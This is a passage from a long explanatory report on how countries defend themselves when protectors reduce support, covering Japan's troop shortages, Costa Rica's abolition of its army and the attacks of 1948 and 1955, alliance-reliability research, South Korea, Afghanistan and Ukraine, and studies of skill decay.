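The third row limits the first, because a missile that flies 1,000 kilometres is useful only if someone can find and track its target. Since 1967, Japan's policy has been not to own nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. An expert panel was expected to support keeping that policy while noting calls to debate the ban on allowing them in, according to China Central Television's *日本拟年内修订“安保三文件”* (2026). Allowing American nuclear weapons in would deepen Japan's reliance on its protector.

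About 45,000 Japanese and 12,000 American troops took part in the October 2026 exercise in which soldiers first practised with the Type-25 launcher. Japan is taking over some of its ally's tasks with the ally's help, as it did in 1950, but its ability to perform them alone has not been tested.

### More money, fewer soldiers

Japan can now pay for weapons more easily than it can find people to use them. In fiscal 2025 the Self-Defense Forces had 217,701 members and had filled 88.1 per cent of their posts, according to a report in the Communist Party's newspaper based on Defence Ministry figures (Shimbun Akahata, 2026, *自衛官 22万人割れ*). Membership was below 220,000 for the first time since fiscal 1981.

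The ground force is worse off, with 86.5 per cent of its posts filled in March 2026. The ministry plans to cut the force's authorised strength by 10,000, to 139,000, over ten years, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Cut GSDF Personnel by 10,000 in 10 Years* (2026). The cut will remove only empty posts, since at the March rate the force had about 129,000 soldiers, some 10,000 fewer than the new target. The ministry also wants to merge command functions to free people for front-line units, and to save labour with artificial intelligence.

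About 5,000 people leave the forces early each year. 凤凰网's *日本自卫队面临兵源短缺，拟扩大无人机和AI应用、招揽女兵* (2026), which draws on Japanese press reports, cites a senior defence official who admits that under-strength units keep running only because their members overwork. A ruling-party lawmaker said it was unreasonable to cut posts merely because they were empty, and called for better pay instead. The government has raised a new recruit's monthly pay to about 250,000 yen, and women now make up 17.3 per cent of recruits. The defence minister, Koizumi Shinjirō, has ruled out recruiting non-citizens, according to Japan Today's *Koizumi rejects proposal to recruit foreigners for Self-Defense Forces*.

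In 1950 Japan was poor and many young men needed work. The Police Reserve had more than five applicants for each place, and its hardest problem was finding officers. Today Japan has experienced officers, but its birth rate is falling, which training cannot offset. The ministry expects the forces to shrink to 180,000 by 2035 and perhaps to 130,000 by 2045, according to 三立新聞網's *自衛隊10年後恐剩18萬人*. Even after the planned cut, nearly a quarter of all posts would be empty by 2035 if the other services keep their present authorised strength.

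## Costa Rica without an army, 1948–2026

Costa Rica chose to abolish its army in 1948, three years after the Allies disarmed Japan. Exiles based in Nicaragua, a hostile neighbour, attacked the country nine days later and again in 1955. The government survived both attacks, and Costa Rica has never restored its army. Many people credit the country's security guarantee for the government's survival, but Costa Rica also had thousands of men who had recently fought in a civil war.

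### An army of about 300

Costa Rica's army began shrinking in 1919, when a general who had seized power two years earlier fled the country. Civilian governments then cut its budget and spent more on schools and police, according to the political scientist Cristina Eguizábal in Americas Quarterly's *Why Did Costa Rica Really Abolish Its Military?* In 1948 Congress annulled the result of a presidential election, and José Figueres, a coffee grower, raised a rebel force and beat the government in about forty days. On 1 December, as head of the ruling junta, Figueres abolished the army and gave its barracks in central San José, the capital, to the culture ministry for a museum.

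Figueres was not a pacifist. He belonged to the Caribbean Legion, a group of exiles and their allies who wanted to overthrow the region's dictators, including Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua. Van Inwegen (2014), in *The Work of Costa Rica's Many Decisions for Peace*, finds practical motives for abolishing the army: a force of about 300 could not have stopped a foreign invader but could have staged a coup, and its budget could pay for social reforms. The danger of a coup was real. In April 1949, four months after the abolition, Figueres's own security minister seized an artillery barracks, and Figueres needed loyal soldiers and mortars to end the revolt.

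He also had a new security guarantee. In the Rio Treaty of 1947, the American states agreed to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. The Organization of American States (OAS), founded the next year, would decide how to respond. The junta ratified the treaty two weeks before it abolished the army. Robert Woodward, later the US ambassador, said that Costa Rica "simply decided to take all these defensive agreements at their word".

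Article 12 of the 1949 constitution bans the army only "as a permanent institution". The country may keep police, and it may raise military forces for national defence or under an agreement with other American states, as long as civilians control them. Figueres also created a Civil Guard of 1,500, five times the size of the old army. Many of its members had fought for him in the civil war.

### The incursion of December 1948

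In June 1948 the British ambassador reported that Figueres had failed to buy arms abroad and could neither resist nor start an attack. In *Caínes despiadados… Caínes invasores*, Ugalde Quesada (2020) reconstructs the attack that followed, using archives, CIA reports and Costa Rican newspapers, which the junta was censoring at the time.

Late on 10 December, followers of Rafael Calderón Guardia, a former president on the losing side of the civil war, crossed from Nicaragua and took La Cruz, a small town about 15 kilometres from the border. Costa Rica's ambassador in Washington estimated their number at 800. Two captured Nicaraguans said there were 300, at least a third of them from Nicaragua.

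The next day Costa Rica appealed to the OAS, and Figueres made a deal with a general of the Caribbean Legion. About 470 Legion men would join the Costa Rican forces under their own officers and bring some 600 rifles. On 12 December, eleven days after the government had abolished the army, a newspaper printed its call for volunteers to enlist in "the Army" it was forming. Veterans of Figueres's rebel force ran the recruitment, and university professors formed a platoon to patrol the capital.

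The invaders got no further than Santa Rosa, south of La Cruz. Government forces took 38 prisoners in the first clash, at Potrerillos, and fought the invaders again at Santa Rosa on 16 December. OAS investigators arrived the next day. On 20 December six Red Cross volunteers died at Murciélago, near the coast. The government called the deaths murder, while the exiles said the men had died in combat.

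On 24 December the OAS concluded that Nicaragua could and should have stopped the plot. It also told Costa Rica not to harbour armed groups that threatened its neighbours, meaning the Legion. On Christmas Day, despite an OAS ceasefire, attackers at Puerto Soley surprised a garrison of 63 volunteers, who were eating and had put their weapons aside. Costa Rica's ambassador told the OAS that the attackers had machine-gunned 48 of the volunteers and burned the bodies. But ten men reappeared and Nicaragua was holding at least 35, so most of the garrison had survived. The two governments signed a Pact of Amity in February 1949.

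Ugalde Quesada's evidence shows that the junta called for the militia volunteers, chose their officers and brought in foreign fighters within two days. It could do so because its veterans had been at war only eight months earlier. This evidence contradicts Van Inwegen, who describes Costa Rica's response as a "non-militarized defense" and considers the militias spontaneous, with no contact with the junta.

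### The invasion of January 1955

Figueres won the presidential election of 1953, and relations with Somoza soon worsened. In July 1954 the United States warned governments in the region that it would honour the Rio Treaty if anyone attacked Costa Rica, and sent five military transport aircraft on a tour of five countries. In November, after reports of a planned uprising with air support, the Defense Department agreed to send six interceptors to Panama. A secret State Department memorandum, *Possible Attempt to Overthrow Figueres Government in Costa Rica* (Sparks, 1954), describes both moves. Figueres told an American diplomat that if the uprising came he would declare war on Nicaragua at once, to force the OAS to act.

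He had reason to doubt that it would act otherwise. When Costa Rica asked the OAS Council for action in April 1954, the council told the two countries to negotiate, according to *Organization of American States*, a summary of the council's business. The dates in the table come mainly from OAS records used in Vanegas Avilés's *El principio de no intervención y las relaciones Costa Rica-Nicaragua en 1955*. Others come from Cascon's *Nicaragua-Costa Rica 1955-56* (1999), Time's *Costa Rica* and *La actividad internacional en Hispanoamérica durante el año 1955*, a Spanish review of the year's diplomacy.

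| January 1955 | Events |
|---|---|
| 8 | Costa Rica asks the OAS to call a meeting of foreign ministers |
| 10 | The OAS Council sees no imminent danger and takes no action |
| 11 | Rebels seize the northern town of Villa Quesada; the council appoints investigators |
| 12 | Costa Rican forces retake the town; the council asks members for observation aircraft |
| 14 | Costa Rica asks the American ambassador for four fighters |
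| 15 | A rebel fighter bombs and strafes the town of Liberia; volunteers fight rebels to the north |
| 16 | At 2 a.m. the council votes to ask for the sale; the fighters leave Texas that day |
| 17 | The fighters arrive |
| 19 | Nicaragua complains that two Costa Rican aircraft crossed the border while bombing La Cruz |
| 20 | The OAS is setting up a buffer zone along the border |
| 24–25 | The government is in control; Nicaragua interns about 300 retreating rebels |

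The records support the story that the United States sold Costa Rica its fighters for a dollar each, though the sale was probably a loan in practice. Woodward's *Telegram From the Ambassador in Costa Rica* confirms that the president and three senior officials urgently asked for four P-51s, American fighters from the Second World War, with bombs and ammunition. Woodward wanted to lend them. If American law prevented a loan, he suggested a sale in which Costa Rica could return undamaged aircraft before having to pay. Oregon Daily Emerald's *Costa Rica Buys US Planes for $1* (1955), an Associated Press report, quotes a Costa Rican official who understood the price to be one dollar each. The Spanish review gives the same figure, and Vanegas Avilés calls the price symbolic.

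The aircraft arrived three days after the request and were apparently in action two days later. That speed depended on pilots Costa Rica already had. They had chosen the type of aircraft themselves and were confident that four or five of them could fly it.

Volunteers did most of the fighting. Valverde Barrantes, in *Héroes de Palmares de 1955*, puts their number at ten thousand, while Woodward estimated that there were about 500 rebels. Some of the volunteers were veterans, including Gonzalo Chanto, a peasant interviewed in The Tico Times' *No Army in Costa Rica*, who fought in both 1948 and 1955. A West Point graduate commanded the rebels, but Time's *Costa Rica Attack That Failed* described them as inept and said they had badly misjudged their own strength.

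Woodward's telegram suggests that Costa Rica would have survived without the fighters. He assumed its forces would defeat the rebels anyway and wanted the aircraft mainly to reduce casualties. The OAS investigators gave much of the credit to their own observers and buffer zone. Once these were in place, the rebels gave up their offensive and withdrew towards Nicaragua. But many of the men Nicaragua had supposedly interned were soon fighting on another part of the border.

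The investigators confirmed that foreigners had helped prepare, finance and arm the attack, and that many of the rebels had come through Nicaragua. But the OAS never formally held Nicaragua responsible, which Vanegas Avilés regards as politics overriding law. Costa Rica and Nicaragua reached a settlement in January 1956.

### American rifles and an international court

Later governments reduced what remained of the old forces. Mario Echandi, president from 1958 to 1962, offered the United States 2,000 small arms in exchange for six tractors, and in 1960 he turned the Civil Guard's barracks into police stations.

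The Nicaraguan revolution of 1979 reversed this for a time. Costa Rican officials planned to arm civil guardsmen as heavily as American infantrymen, and border units were to receive automatic rifles, machine guns, mortars and grenade launchers. In 1985 gunfire from the Nicaraguan side killed two guards, and American special forces began training guardsmen at Murciélago. Critics feared that the country was building a secret army. In *Costa Rica*, a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, Adams (2018) calls this fear unfounded because neither the force's size nor its firepower grew greatly, though few police forces carry mortars.

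The United States also wanted something in return. It was backing the Contras, rebels against Nicaragua's new Sandinista government who used Costa Rican territory. Óscar Arias, who became president in 1986, closed a secret airstrip used to supply them and then negotiated a regional peace plan that Washington disliked. He could resist Costa Rica's protector partly because the country was not under serious attack at the time.

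In late 2010 Nicaraguan soldiers set up a post on the northern tip of Isla Calero, an island at the mouth of the San Juan River, and began digging a canal through it. Costa Rica sent armed police to the area and took the case to the International Court of Justice. In March 2011 the court ordered both countries to keep soldiers and police out of the disputed area. In December 2015 it ruled that the land belonged to Costa Rica, and in 2018 it awarded the country about $379,000 in compensation.

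The dispute over who owned about three square kilometres of wetland took five years to settle. Costa Rica could wait because nobody had seized a city or a port. Adams argues that armed police are useful because diplomacy is slow, though using them could reduce the foreign sympathy Costa Rica relies on.

### Ransomware and organised crime

In April 2022 Conti, a Russian-speaking criminal group, broke into the finance ministry's computers, encrypted data and demanded $10 million, which the government refused to pay. Officials shut down the main tax and customs systems, which stayed offline until June, and traders had to use paper forms. Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, his first day as president. On 31 May another group, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals, and its staff also went back to paper.

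The United States, Spain, Israel and Microsoft helped Costa Rica to contain the damage and recover. The United States also offered up to $10 million for information on Conti's leaders, and in 2023 it promised $25 million to improve Costa Rica's cyber defences. Most of this help arrived after the harm was done. In 1955 Costa Rica had pilots ready to fly borrowed aircraft, but in 2022 it had only a small national team for responding to cyberattacks, and many public bodies had weak defences.

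Organised crime is a greater danger to most Costa Ricans today. Traffickers ship cocaine through the country's ports and waters, and rival gangs fight over routes and local sales. In 2023 the country of about five million people had a record 907 homicides, and the totals for the next two years were only slightly lower. Costa Rica has patrolled its seas jointly with the United States since 1999, and in 2025 it amended its constitution so it could extradite its own citizens for drug trafficking. The Tico Times reports that in May 2026 the new president, Laura Fernández, ordered polygraph tests for officials involved in her security strategy, and then widened the order. Foreign ships can intercept cocaine at sea, but Costa Rica still needs police and judges who do not take bribes from the gangs.

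### How much the guarantee explains

Figueres believed the guarantee had made an army unnecessary. In a 1983 interview he said that Costa Rica had tested the Rio Treaty twice and that it had worked. The best evidence that the treaty worked is that Nicaragua's army never invaded openly. Somoza had more soldiers and aircraft than Costa Rica, but he relied on exiles and denied involvement. In 1948, according to the OAS report, Nicaraguan support for the rebels fell after the first day. The American warning of July 1954 probably had a similar effect, though nobody can prove what Somoza would have done without it.

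The attacks on Costa Rica after it abolished its army were small, and it met them with thousands of armed men. The army it abolished had just lost a war to amateurs, so the country gave up very little military strength. This weakens the claim that a treaty alone protected it.

The United States also had its own reasons to help. The Spectator's *Costa Rica* (1955) cited the American desire for stability near the Panama Canal. Woodward hoped that helping Costa Rica would strengthen the OAS and discourage small countries from buying costly weapons "which they can misuse". Months earlier, the United States had backed an invasion of Guatemala by exiles from a neighbouring country, much like the one it now opposed. González Vargas's *Las relaciones entre Costa Rica y los Estados Unidos* finds that some State Department officials favoured Calderón Guardia's side in 1955 because they considered Figueres's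 reforms too radical. If those officials had prevailed, the same treaty might have produced only another recommendation to negotiate.

Both explanations are partly right. The guarantee probably kept Nicaragua's army at home, while veterans and volunteers dealt with the exiles. Costa Rica has never faced a large invasion, so its history cannot show whether it could survive one, with or without its protector's help. One country's record also cannot establish how often allies keep such promises.

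No one knows how long Costa Rica would now need to build an army. In 1948 it took days, because the men had just come home from a war. Anyone who fought in 1955 is now in their late eighties or older. Article 12 of the constitution would still let the government start recruiting in an emergency, but the government would have to find officers who had commanded soldiers in battle, and it has trained none for decades.

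## Alliance guarantees and the clients whose protectors left, 1949–2022

Costa Rica's treaty was one of many. Storm's *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023) counts 265 defence alliances formed between 1816 and 2003, 161 of them in 1945 or later. In NATO, founded in 1949, and in most other American alliances, one very strong state promised to defend much weaker ones. Researchers have asked why weaker allies let their own forces run down and how often the promised help arrives. South Korea, Afghanistan and Ukraine each had to fight, or prepare to fight, with less outside protection than they had hoped for.

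### Why allies let their own defence shrink

An army that deters an attack on an alliance protects every member, including those that paid little for it. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) analysed what happens when each government buys only as much defence as suits itself. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that pay the same price for defence, though Big Atlantis values it more.

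In this invented example, a unit of defence costs 3. If the two countries already have Q units between them, another is worth 12 − Q to Big Atlantis and half as much to Little Atlantis. Each country buys until another unit is worth no more than it costs. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy 9 units and Little Atlantis 6. In an alliance, Big Atlantis's 9 units protect both countries, and another would be worth only about 1.5 to Little Atlantis, so it buys none. The pair also ends up with too little defence, because a tenth unit would be worth about 4.5 to the two together and both could gain by sharing its cost.

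In Olson and Zeckhauser's example, Little Atlantis buys no defence because the example leaves out how the money it saves affects its spending. When they include this effect, the smaller ally usually contributes something, but less than its share. They expected the imbalance to disappear in a major war, when countries want all the defence they can get. Britain, for instance, kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while American strength grew.

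The model includes no time for rebuilding. If Big Atlantis leaves, Little Atlantis will want its 6 units back and can buy them at once, which no real government could do.

Evidence for this behaviour, which economists call free-riding, is mixed. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence, Belgium 3.7 and Luxembourg 1.7. But Portugal, with one of NATO's smallest economies, spent 7.7 per cent, largely because it was fighting wars in its African colonies. As *Free-riding in alliances* points out, large countries also have wider military interests, so their higher spending doesn't prove that small ones are free-riding. A study by Josh Alley, summarised by Statecraft Lab (2021), finds that free-riding based on economic size is unusual.

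Kuokštytė and Kuokštis (2024), in *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, measured how 27 NATO members responded to one another's budgets. If all of a member's allies permanently raised their spending by 1 per cent, the member cut its own by a total of 0.21 to 0.31 per cent over fifteen years. This effect is too small to explain why an ally with a large budget might be unable to fight alone. Budget totals also don't show how far a member relies on American enablers.

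James Morrow suggested in 1991 that weak and strong states want different things from an unequal alliance, in which "one ally gains security and the other autonomy". The weaker state provides military bases or a say over its policies, which give the stronger one more freedom to pursue its aims. Morrow tested the idea on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965, according to Miyaoka's *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model*. Since the weaker ally's main contribution isn't its army, the bargain can survive even if that army shrinks. Miyaoka objects that the United States has expected its allies to contribute forces as well. Japan increasingly did so, yet the area of the American bases there hardly changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, which suggests that a client that rebuilds its forces doesn't necessarily regain its autonomy.

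Clients also worry about how their protector will interpret a build-up. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, describes a tension between the fear of abandonment and the fear of entrapment, or being dragged into an ally's war. A client that follows its protector into distant conflicts reduces the risk of abandonment but increases the risk of entrapment. Snyder considered the tension weaker in Cold War NATO than among the European powers before 1914, because the United States had its own reasons to contain the Soviet Union. An ally that believed this had less reason to guard against abandonment. An ally that did fear abandonment might still delay rearming, according to Defense Priorities' *Achieving burden-sharing* (2025), because stronger forces would give the Americans an excuse to leave.

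### How often allies kept their promises

The first statistical studies, in the 1980s, found that states joined their allies' wars in only 23 to 27 per cent of cases. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, argued that such studies counted states as unreliable even when their treaties did not oblige them to join. Many treaties apply only to a particular enemy or region, and some don't require anyone to fight.

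Leeds and colleagues checked what each treaty required. They took a list of wars, identified the participants with allies, and checked whether each war met the treaty's conditions for help. They treated each alliance that a war activated as a separate case. They counted a promise as kept if the ally fought beside its partner, or stayed neutral when it had promised only neutrality. They counted it as broken if the ally fought against its partner or failed to send promised help. By this standard, states kept their promises 74.5 per cent of the time in wars before 1945.

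In 2018 Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended the method to 2003. Storm reports that they found allies kept 50 per cent of promises of all kinds and 41 per cent of defence pacts. The postwar cases account for much of the fall from Leeds and colleagues' figure. Storm counts 59 cases in the newer data before 1945 and 43 from then on. Storm also quotes a rate of 13.95 per cent for defence alliances without stating the period, but that equals six cases in 43, so it almost certainly covers only the later years. If so, allies kept their promises in 36 of the 59 earlier cases, or 61 per cent. The rest of the gap probably reflects the promises each figure covers, because Leeds and colleagues included non-aggression pacts, which a state can keep by doing nothing.

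The decline in states' reliability as allies after 1945 may be smaller than it appears, because Berkemeier and Fuhrmann counted only interstate wars with at least 500 battle deaths in a year. They treated an ally as a participant only if it contributed at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 dead. NATO has activated its mutual defence clause once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which don't count because no state carried them out. The incursions into Costa Rica would not count either.

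The rule produces odd results for the United States, which had five such cases between 1945 and 2003 and, according to the data, kept none of its promises. Two of the five come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. Both were American allies, so the United States could not have fought for one without breaking its promise to the other. In a third case, in 1958, China shelled islands held by Taiwan. The Americans sent warships, escorted supply convoys and provided missiles, and Taiwan kept the islands. It counts as a broken promise in the data because the Americans did not enter the fighting.

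Neither study can measure deterrence, because both include only alliances tested by war and so leave out any that deterred every attacker. Aggressors are also likely to choose victims whose allies look unreliable, so the wars studied will overrepresent unreliable alliances. Of the defence alliances active before 1945, 53 per cent were tested by war, compared with 19 per cent of those active between 1945 and 2003. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to know which attacks would have happened without the alliance.

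The rates are therefore a poor guide to whether a particular ally will help. According to research described by IGCC, a University of California institute, reliability depends on the strategic situation and on opportunities to back out, rather than on whether the allies are democracies. A client would learn more about its protector's reliability from the protector's current interests than from the protector's form of government.

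### South Korea after 1969

The United States defended South Korea against the North from 1950 to 1953, then signed a defence treaty with it and kept about 60,000 troops there. From 1965 South Korea sent up to 50,000 soldiers at a time to Vietnam, partly to persuade the Americans to stay in Korea. It accepted what Snyder calls entrapment, being drawn into an ally's war, to avoid being abandoned by that ally.

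In July 1969 President Richard Nixon said that the United States would expect Asian countries to take increasing responsibility for their own defence. The following year Washington told South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, that it would withdraw a division, and by spring 1971 about 20,000 American troops had left. Park had reason to worry, because North Korean commandos had come within a few hundred metres of his residence in 1968.

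South Korea already had an army of more than half a million men, many of them with experience in Vietnam, but it lacked an arms industry. Park founded a weapons research agency in 1970, and in November 1971 he ordered it to produce prototypes of basic infantry weapons within weeks. Engineers took apart and copied American mortars, rocket launchers and grenades. The first results were crude, but by 1974 a factory was making American M16 rifles under licence. The government introduced a special defence tax in 1975, and in 1978 South Korea tested a ballistic missile based on an American anti-aircraft design. The first Korean-built tank, designed by an American company, did not enter service until the second half of the 1980s.

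The United States kept most of its troops in South Korea and spent about $1.5 billion modernising South Korean forces. Jimmy Carter promised during his 1976 presidential campaign to withdraw the remaining ground troops, but officials and members of Congress resisted, and new intelligence showed that North Korea was stronger than previously thought. Carter suspended the plan in 1979, after only a few thousand troops had left. By then South Korea had raised its defence spending to around 6 per cent of national product. Defense Priorities attributes the increase partly to Carter's public promise, which made the threat of withdrawal believable even though it was never fully carried out.

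Park also began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s and negotiated with France to buy a plant that could extract plutonium. American officials warned that this would put the whole alliance at risk, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976. Some research continued until Park's assassination in 1979. That year South Korea also agreed to limit its missiles to a range of 180 kilometres in return for American technical help. The United States wanted South Korea to become more self-reliant, but only with weapons it approved of.

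Command was the slowest part of South Korea's defense to recover. In 2022, half a century after the American division left, an American general would still have commanded the country's main forces in a war. South Korea had by then become a major arms exporter, so the arrangement reflected a wish to keep the Americans involved as well as a lack of skill.

### Afghanistan, 2002–2021

Afghanistan differed from other clients because its protector had created its army. The United States and its allies began training a new Afghan force in 2002, after overthrowing the Taliban, the Islamist movement that had ruled most of the country. The force collapsed in August 2021. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), puts the force's cost at nearly $90 billion over two decades. The Americans had supplied more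 than 600,000 weapons, 80,000 vehicles and 300 aircraft.

American forces in Afghanistan had two conflicting jobs: to defeat the Taliban quickly and to teach Afghans to do it. American troops fought better, so they often led the missions or provided the air strikes, medical evacuation, supplies and intelligence. This won battles but gave the Afghans little practice in fighting alone. When the Americans found corruption in Afghan supply and administration, they took over those processes too, which left Afghan officials with even less experience. The highest rating any Afghan unit received during the handover of security was "independent with advisors".

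Training was also rushed. In 2005, only 3,900 of 34,000 supposedly trained policemen had completed the eight-week basic course. In 2007, the army cut its own basic course from fourteen weeks to ten. The special forces did much better, because American special operations units trained them thoroughly and persistently.

In 2015, after most foreign combat troops had left Afghanistan, the Taliban captured Kunduz, the first provincial capital to fall since 2001, and the Afghan army's 215th Corps collapsed in the southern province of Helmand. The United States sent special forces, aircraft and later Marines back into the fighting. In 2019 it carried out 7,423 air strikes, the most in at least a decade. This support held the front, but it remained unclear whether Afghan forces could hold it alone.

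In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw all its troops and contractors. The Afghan government had no part in the talks, but the United States pressed it to release 5,000 Taliban prisoners. Press reports said most of them went back to the war. American air strikes fell sharply. Sami Sadat, who later commanded the 215th Corps, told SIGAR, the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, that the average soldier switched to "survival mode" and became open to deals with the enemy.

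The air force was the Afghans' main advantage, but nobody expected it to sustain itself before 2030. Afghan mechanics could do much of the maintenance on their old Russian-made helicopters, but the Americans had been replacing these with Black Hawks, which foreign contractors maintained. After the contractors began leaving in May 2021, fewer aircraft could fly. The army needed aircraft to carry supplies as well as to attack, because it could not move its stocks by road fast enough. Units at the front ran short of ammunition, food and water while depots elsewhere were full.

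President Ashraf Ghani weakened the army further by repeatedly replacing commanders and appointing loyalists, often from favoured ethnic groups, while young officers trained by the Americans lost influence. On 1 August 2021 Ghani announced a plan to turn the war around in six months. The Taliban captured 33 of the 34 provincial capitals in ten days from 6 August. Many garrisons surrendered after negotiations, and some northern capitals fell with little or no fighting. Ghani fled on 15 August. The 215th Corps, which had collapsed in 2015, was the last corps still fighting, and it held out for two more days until it was ordered to stop.

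The Pentagon's inspector general reported that the collapse was faster than American intelligence, the Afghan government or even the Taliban had expected (Storch, 2023). Its speed suggests that fear of being the last to surrender caused much of it. A commander who expected the neighbouring district to make a deal had good reason to make one first.

Defense One's *U.S. Lacked ‘Political Will’, Resources To Build Up Afghan Forces, Report Finds* (2023) quotes SIGAR's conclusion that the February 2020 decision "sealed" the Afghan forces' fate. Many of SIGAR's witnesses were former Afghan officials with an obvious motive to blame Washington, and the Pentagon disputed some of the findings. But the events of 2015 support the central point about dependence. Unwillingness to fight is also a poor explanation on its own, because more than 60,000 Afghan soldiers and police had died in the war.

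### Ukraine, 2014–2022

Ukraine never had a security guarantee. When it agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but not to defend it. Russia broke its promise in February 2014 by sending troops into Crimea, days after mass protests had driven Ukraine's president from power.

Ukraine inherited about 780,000 Soviet troops in 1991, cut its forces for two decades, and ended conscription only months before Russia invaded Crimea. In March 2014 the acting defence minister, Ihor Tenyukh, reported that about 6,000 of the 41,000 ground troops were ready for combat. Ukraine lost Crimea almost without fighting, and many of its servicemen there joined the Russian side.

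In spring 2014, Russian-backed fighters seized towns in the eastern region of Donbas. Volunteers formed battalions, and civilians paid for boots, body armour and medical kits. These units and the remains of the regular army had recaptured much of the region by August, when Russian regular troops crossed the border and defeated them at Ilovaisk. After another defeat at Debaltseve in February 2015, a ceasefire reduced the fighting to a long, low-level war. Ukraine had lost territory, but it kept its government and most of its industry, and it had seven years to rebuild its forces before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

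Ukraine brought back conscription in 2014 and increased defence spending, which reached 3.2 per cent of national product in 2021. A plan adopted in 2016 aimed to bring the forces up to NATO standards by 2020. The army gave sergeants more responsibility and created a separate special forces command. Many other planned changes came late or were never carried out, and corruption in arms purchases continued.

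The war in Donbas strengthened Ukraine's army in ways the reforms could not. Units rotated through the front, so officers learned to supply and command troops under fire, and soldiers who left the army formed a reserve. By early 2022 Ukraine had around 400,000 veterans of that war. American, British and Canadian instructors, who arrived in 2015, trained tens of thousands of soldiers, mostly far from the front. Unlike the Americans in Afghanistan, they did not fight alongside the troops they trained or call in air strikes for them, so the Ukrainians had to manage on their own, sometimes badly.

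Ukraine also controlled most of its own maintenance. Its tanks, guns and aircraft were largely Soviet types, which its factories had helped to build and could repair. Foreign governments supplied equipment that Ukraine lacked, including American Javelin anti-tank missiles from 2018.

In mid-February 2022, with Russian troops massed on the border, the foreign instructors left. Russia invaded on 24 February, and by early April Ukrainian forces had driven it back from Kyiv. Russia had planned for weak resistance and let its columns run short of fuel, which helped Ukraine. Ukraine did much worse in the south, where it lost the city of Kherson within about a week. By early summer it was running low on shells for its Soviet-type guns. It came to depend on Western artillery, ammunition and intelligence, which left it vulnerable when American policy changed in 2025.

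### Why Afghanistan fell and the others survived

| | South Korea | Afghanistan | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | About a year before the first division left | 18 months from the agreement to the collapse | Eight years from the first invasion to the second |
| **Maintenance and supply** | American weapons, with growing domestic production | Foreign contractors and a few overworked aircraft | Mostly its own factories and depots |
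| **Political cohesion** | Authoritarian government, broad fear of the North | Contested government, constant changes of commander | Divided in early 2014, much more united by 2022 |
| **Outside help** | Treaty and about 40,000 troops remained | Money continued; troops and contractors left | Training, then weapons and intelligence |

South Korea had the easiest task. Its protector only partly withdrew, and North Korea did not invade, so the South's new industry never faced the test that the other two did.

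Advance notice helped only clients that could use it. South Korea and Ukraine built factories and trained officers in the time they had. Afghanistan had eighteen months, far too little for an air force that needed at least nine more years. The Taliban and each local commander could also work out from the published withdrawal dates how long the Taliban had to wait.

Afghanistan's earlier history helps separate the effects of losing troops from those of losing supplies. Mohammad Najibullah's communist government survived for three years after Soviet forces left in February 1989, though many observers had expected it to fall within months. It repelled a major attack on Jalalabad that spring. Moscow was still sending weapons, fuel, food and money, which Najibullah used to pay militias. The aid ended at the start of 1992, important militias changed sides, and the government fell in April. Najibullah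 faced the same ethnic divisions as Ghani, so those divisions alone can't explain the speed of the collapse in 2021. But Najibullah's enemies were less united than the Taliban, and some Soviet advisers had stayed.

Cohesion is the hardest of these factors to judge because it depends partly on the others. Ukraine's president stayed in Kyiv in 2022 while his army was still fighting outside the city, but Afghanistan's president fled Kabul after six of his country's seven army corps had surrendered or dissolved. Soldiers have more reason to trust their government if they expect to receive ammunition and to be evacuated when wounded. Ukraine was in political turmoil in 2014 and still recovered, largely because Russia stopped after taking part of the country, whereas the Taliban kept advancing.

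## Measurements of how fast skills and know-how fade, 1990–2026

The cases of South Korea, Afghanistan and Ukraine show how countries coped as their protection changed, but not how much of their trouble came from lost skill rather than from money, politics or the enemy. Psychologists and economists have measured skill loss more directly, in trainees who stopped practising and in factories that slowed production. Few of the people they studied worked in defence, but the studies give rates of loss.

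### What people forget

In a typical experiment, researchers train people to a set standard, test them, and test them again weeks or months later. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 such results from 53 articles. It expressed each loss as an effect size, d, which is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. After dropping 11 extreme results, the paper found an average loss of 0.95 standard deviations (d = −0.95).

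Their best-known figure is a drop of 1.4 after more than a year without practice, but in their detailed results the drop doesn't grow steadily with time. It averaged about 1.0 within the first week, 1.5 in the second, 0.65 after one to three months, 1.4 after three to six months and 1.3 after more than a year. Only three results cover gaps of over a year, while half cover gaps of one to seven days. Different studies also tested different tasks, so these figures don't show how any single skill declines.

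If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of 1.4 standard deviations means that the average person would now score below about 92 per cent of newly trained people. Arthur and colleagues also misdescribe this drop, writing that the average person performed at less than 92 per cent of the earlier level, which makes the loss sound mild.

Skill at tasks that depend on thinking and deciding faded more (−1.15) than skill at physical ones (−0.75), which suggests that staff officers need refresher training at least as often as gunners. People also lost far more skill when the second test took place in different conditions from the first. That is worrying for soldiers, who never train in quite the conditions they fight in, but it rests on only four results. The evidence conflicts on fixed sequences such as preflight checks. Arthur and colleagues found that people retained these better than continuous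 tasks, while a later meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found the reverse. Arthur and colleagues suspected that their result came from an uneven mix of tasks.

A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 results from 457 reports, all on skills that involve movement. Without practice, people lost half the accuracy they had gained from training after about six and a half months, and half the speed after about 13 months. Occasional chances to perform the skill seemed to slow the loss.

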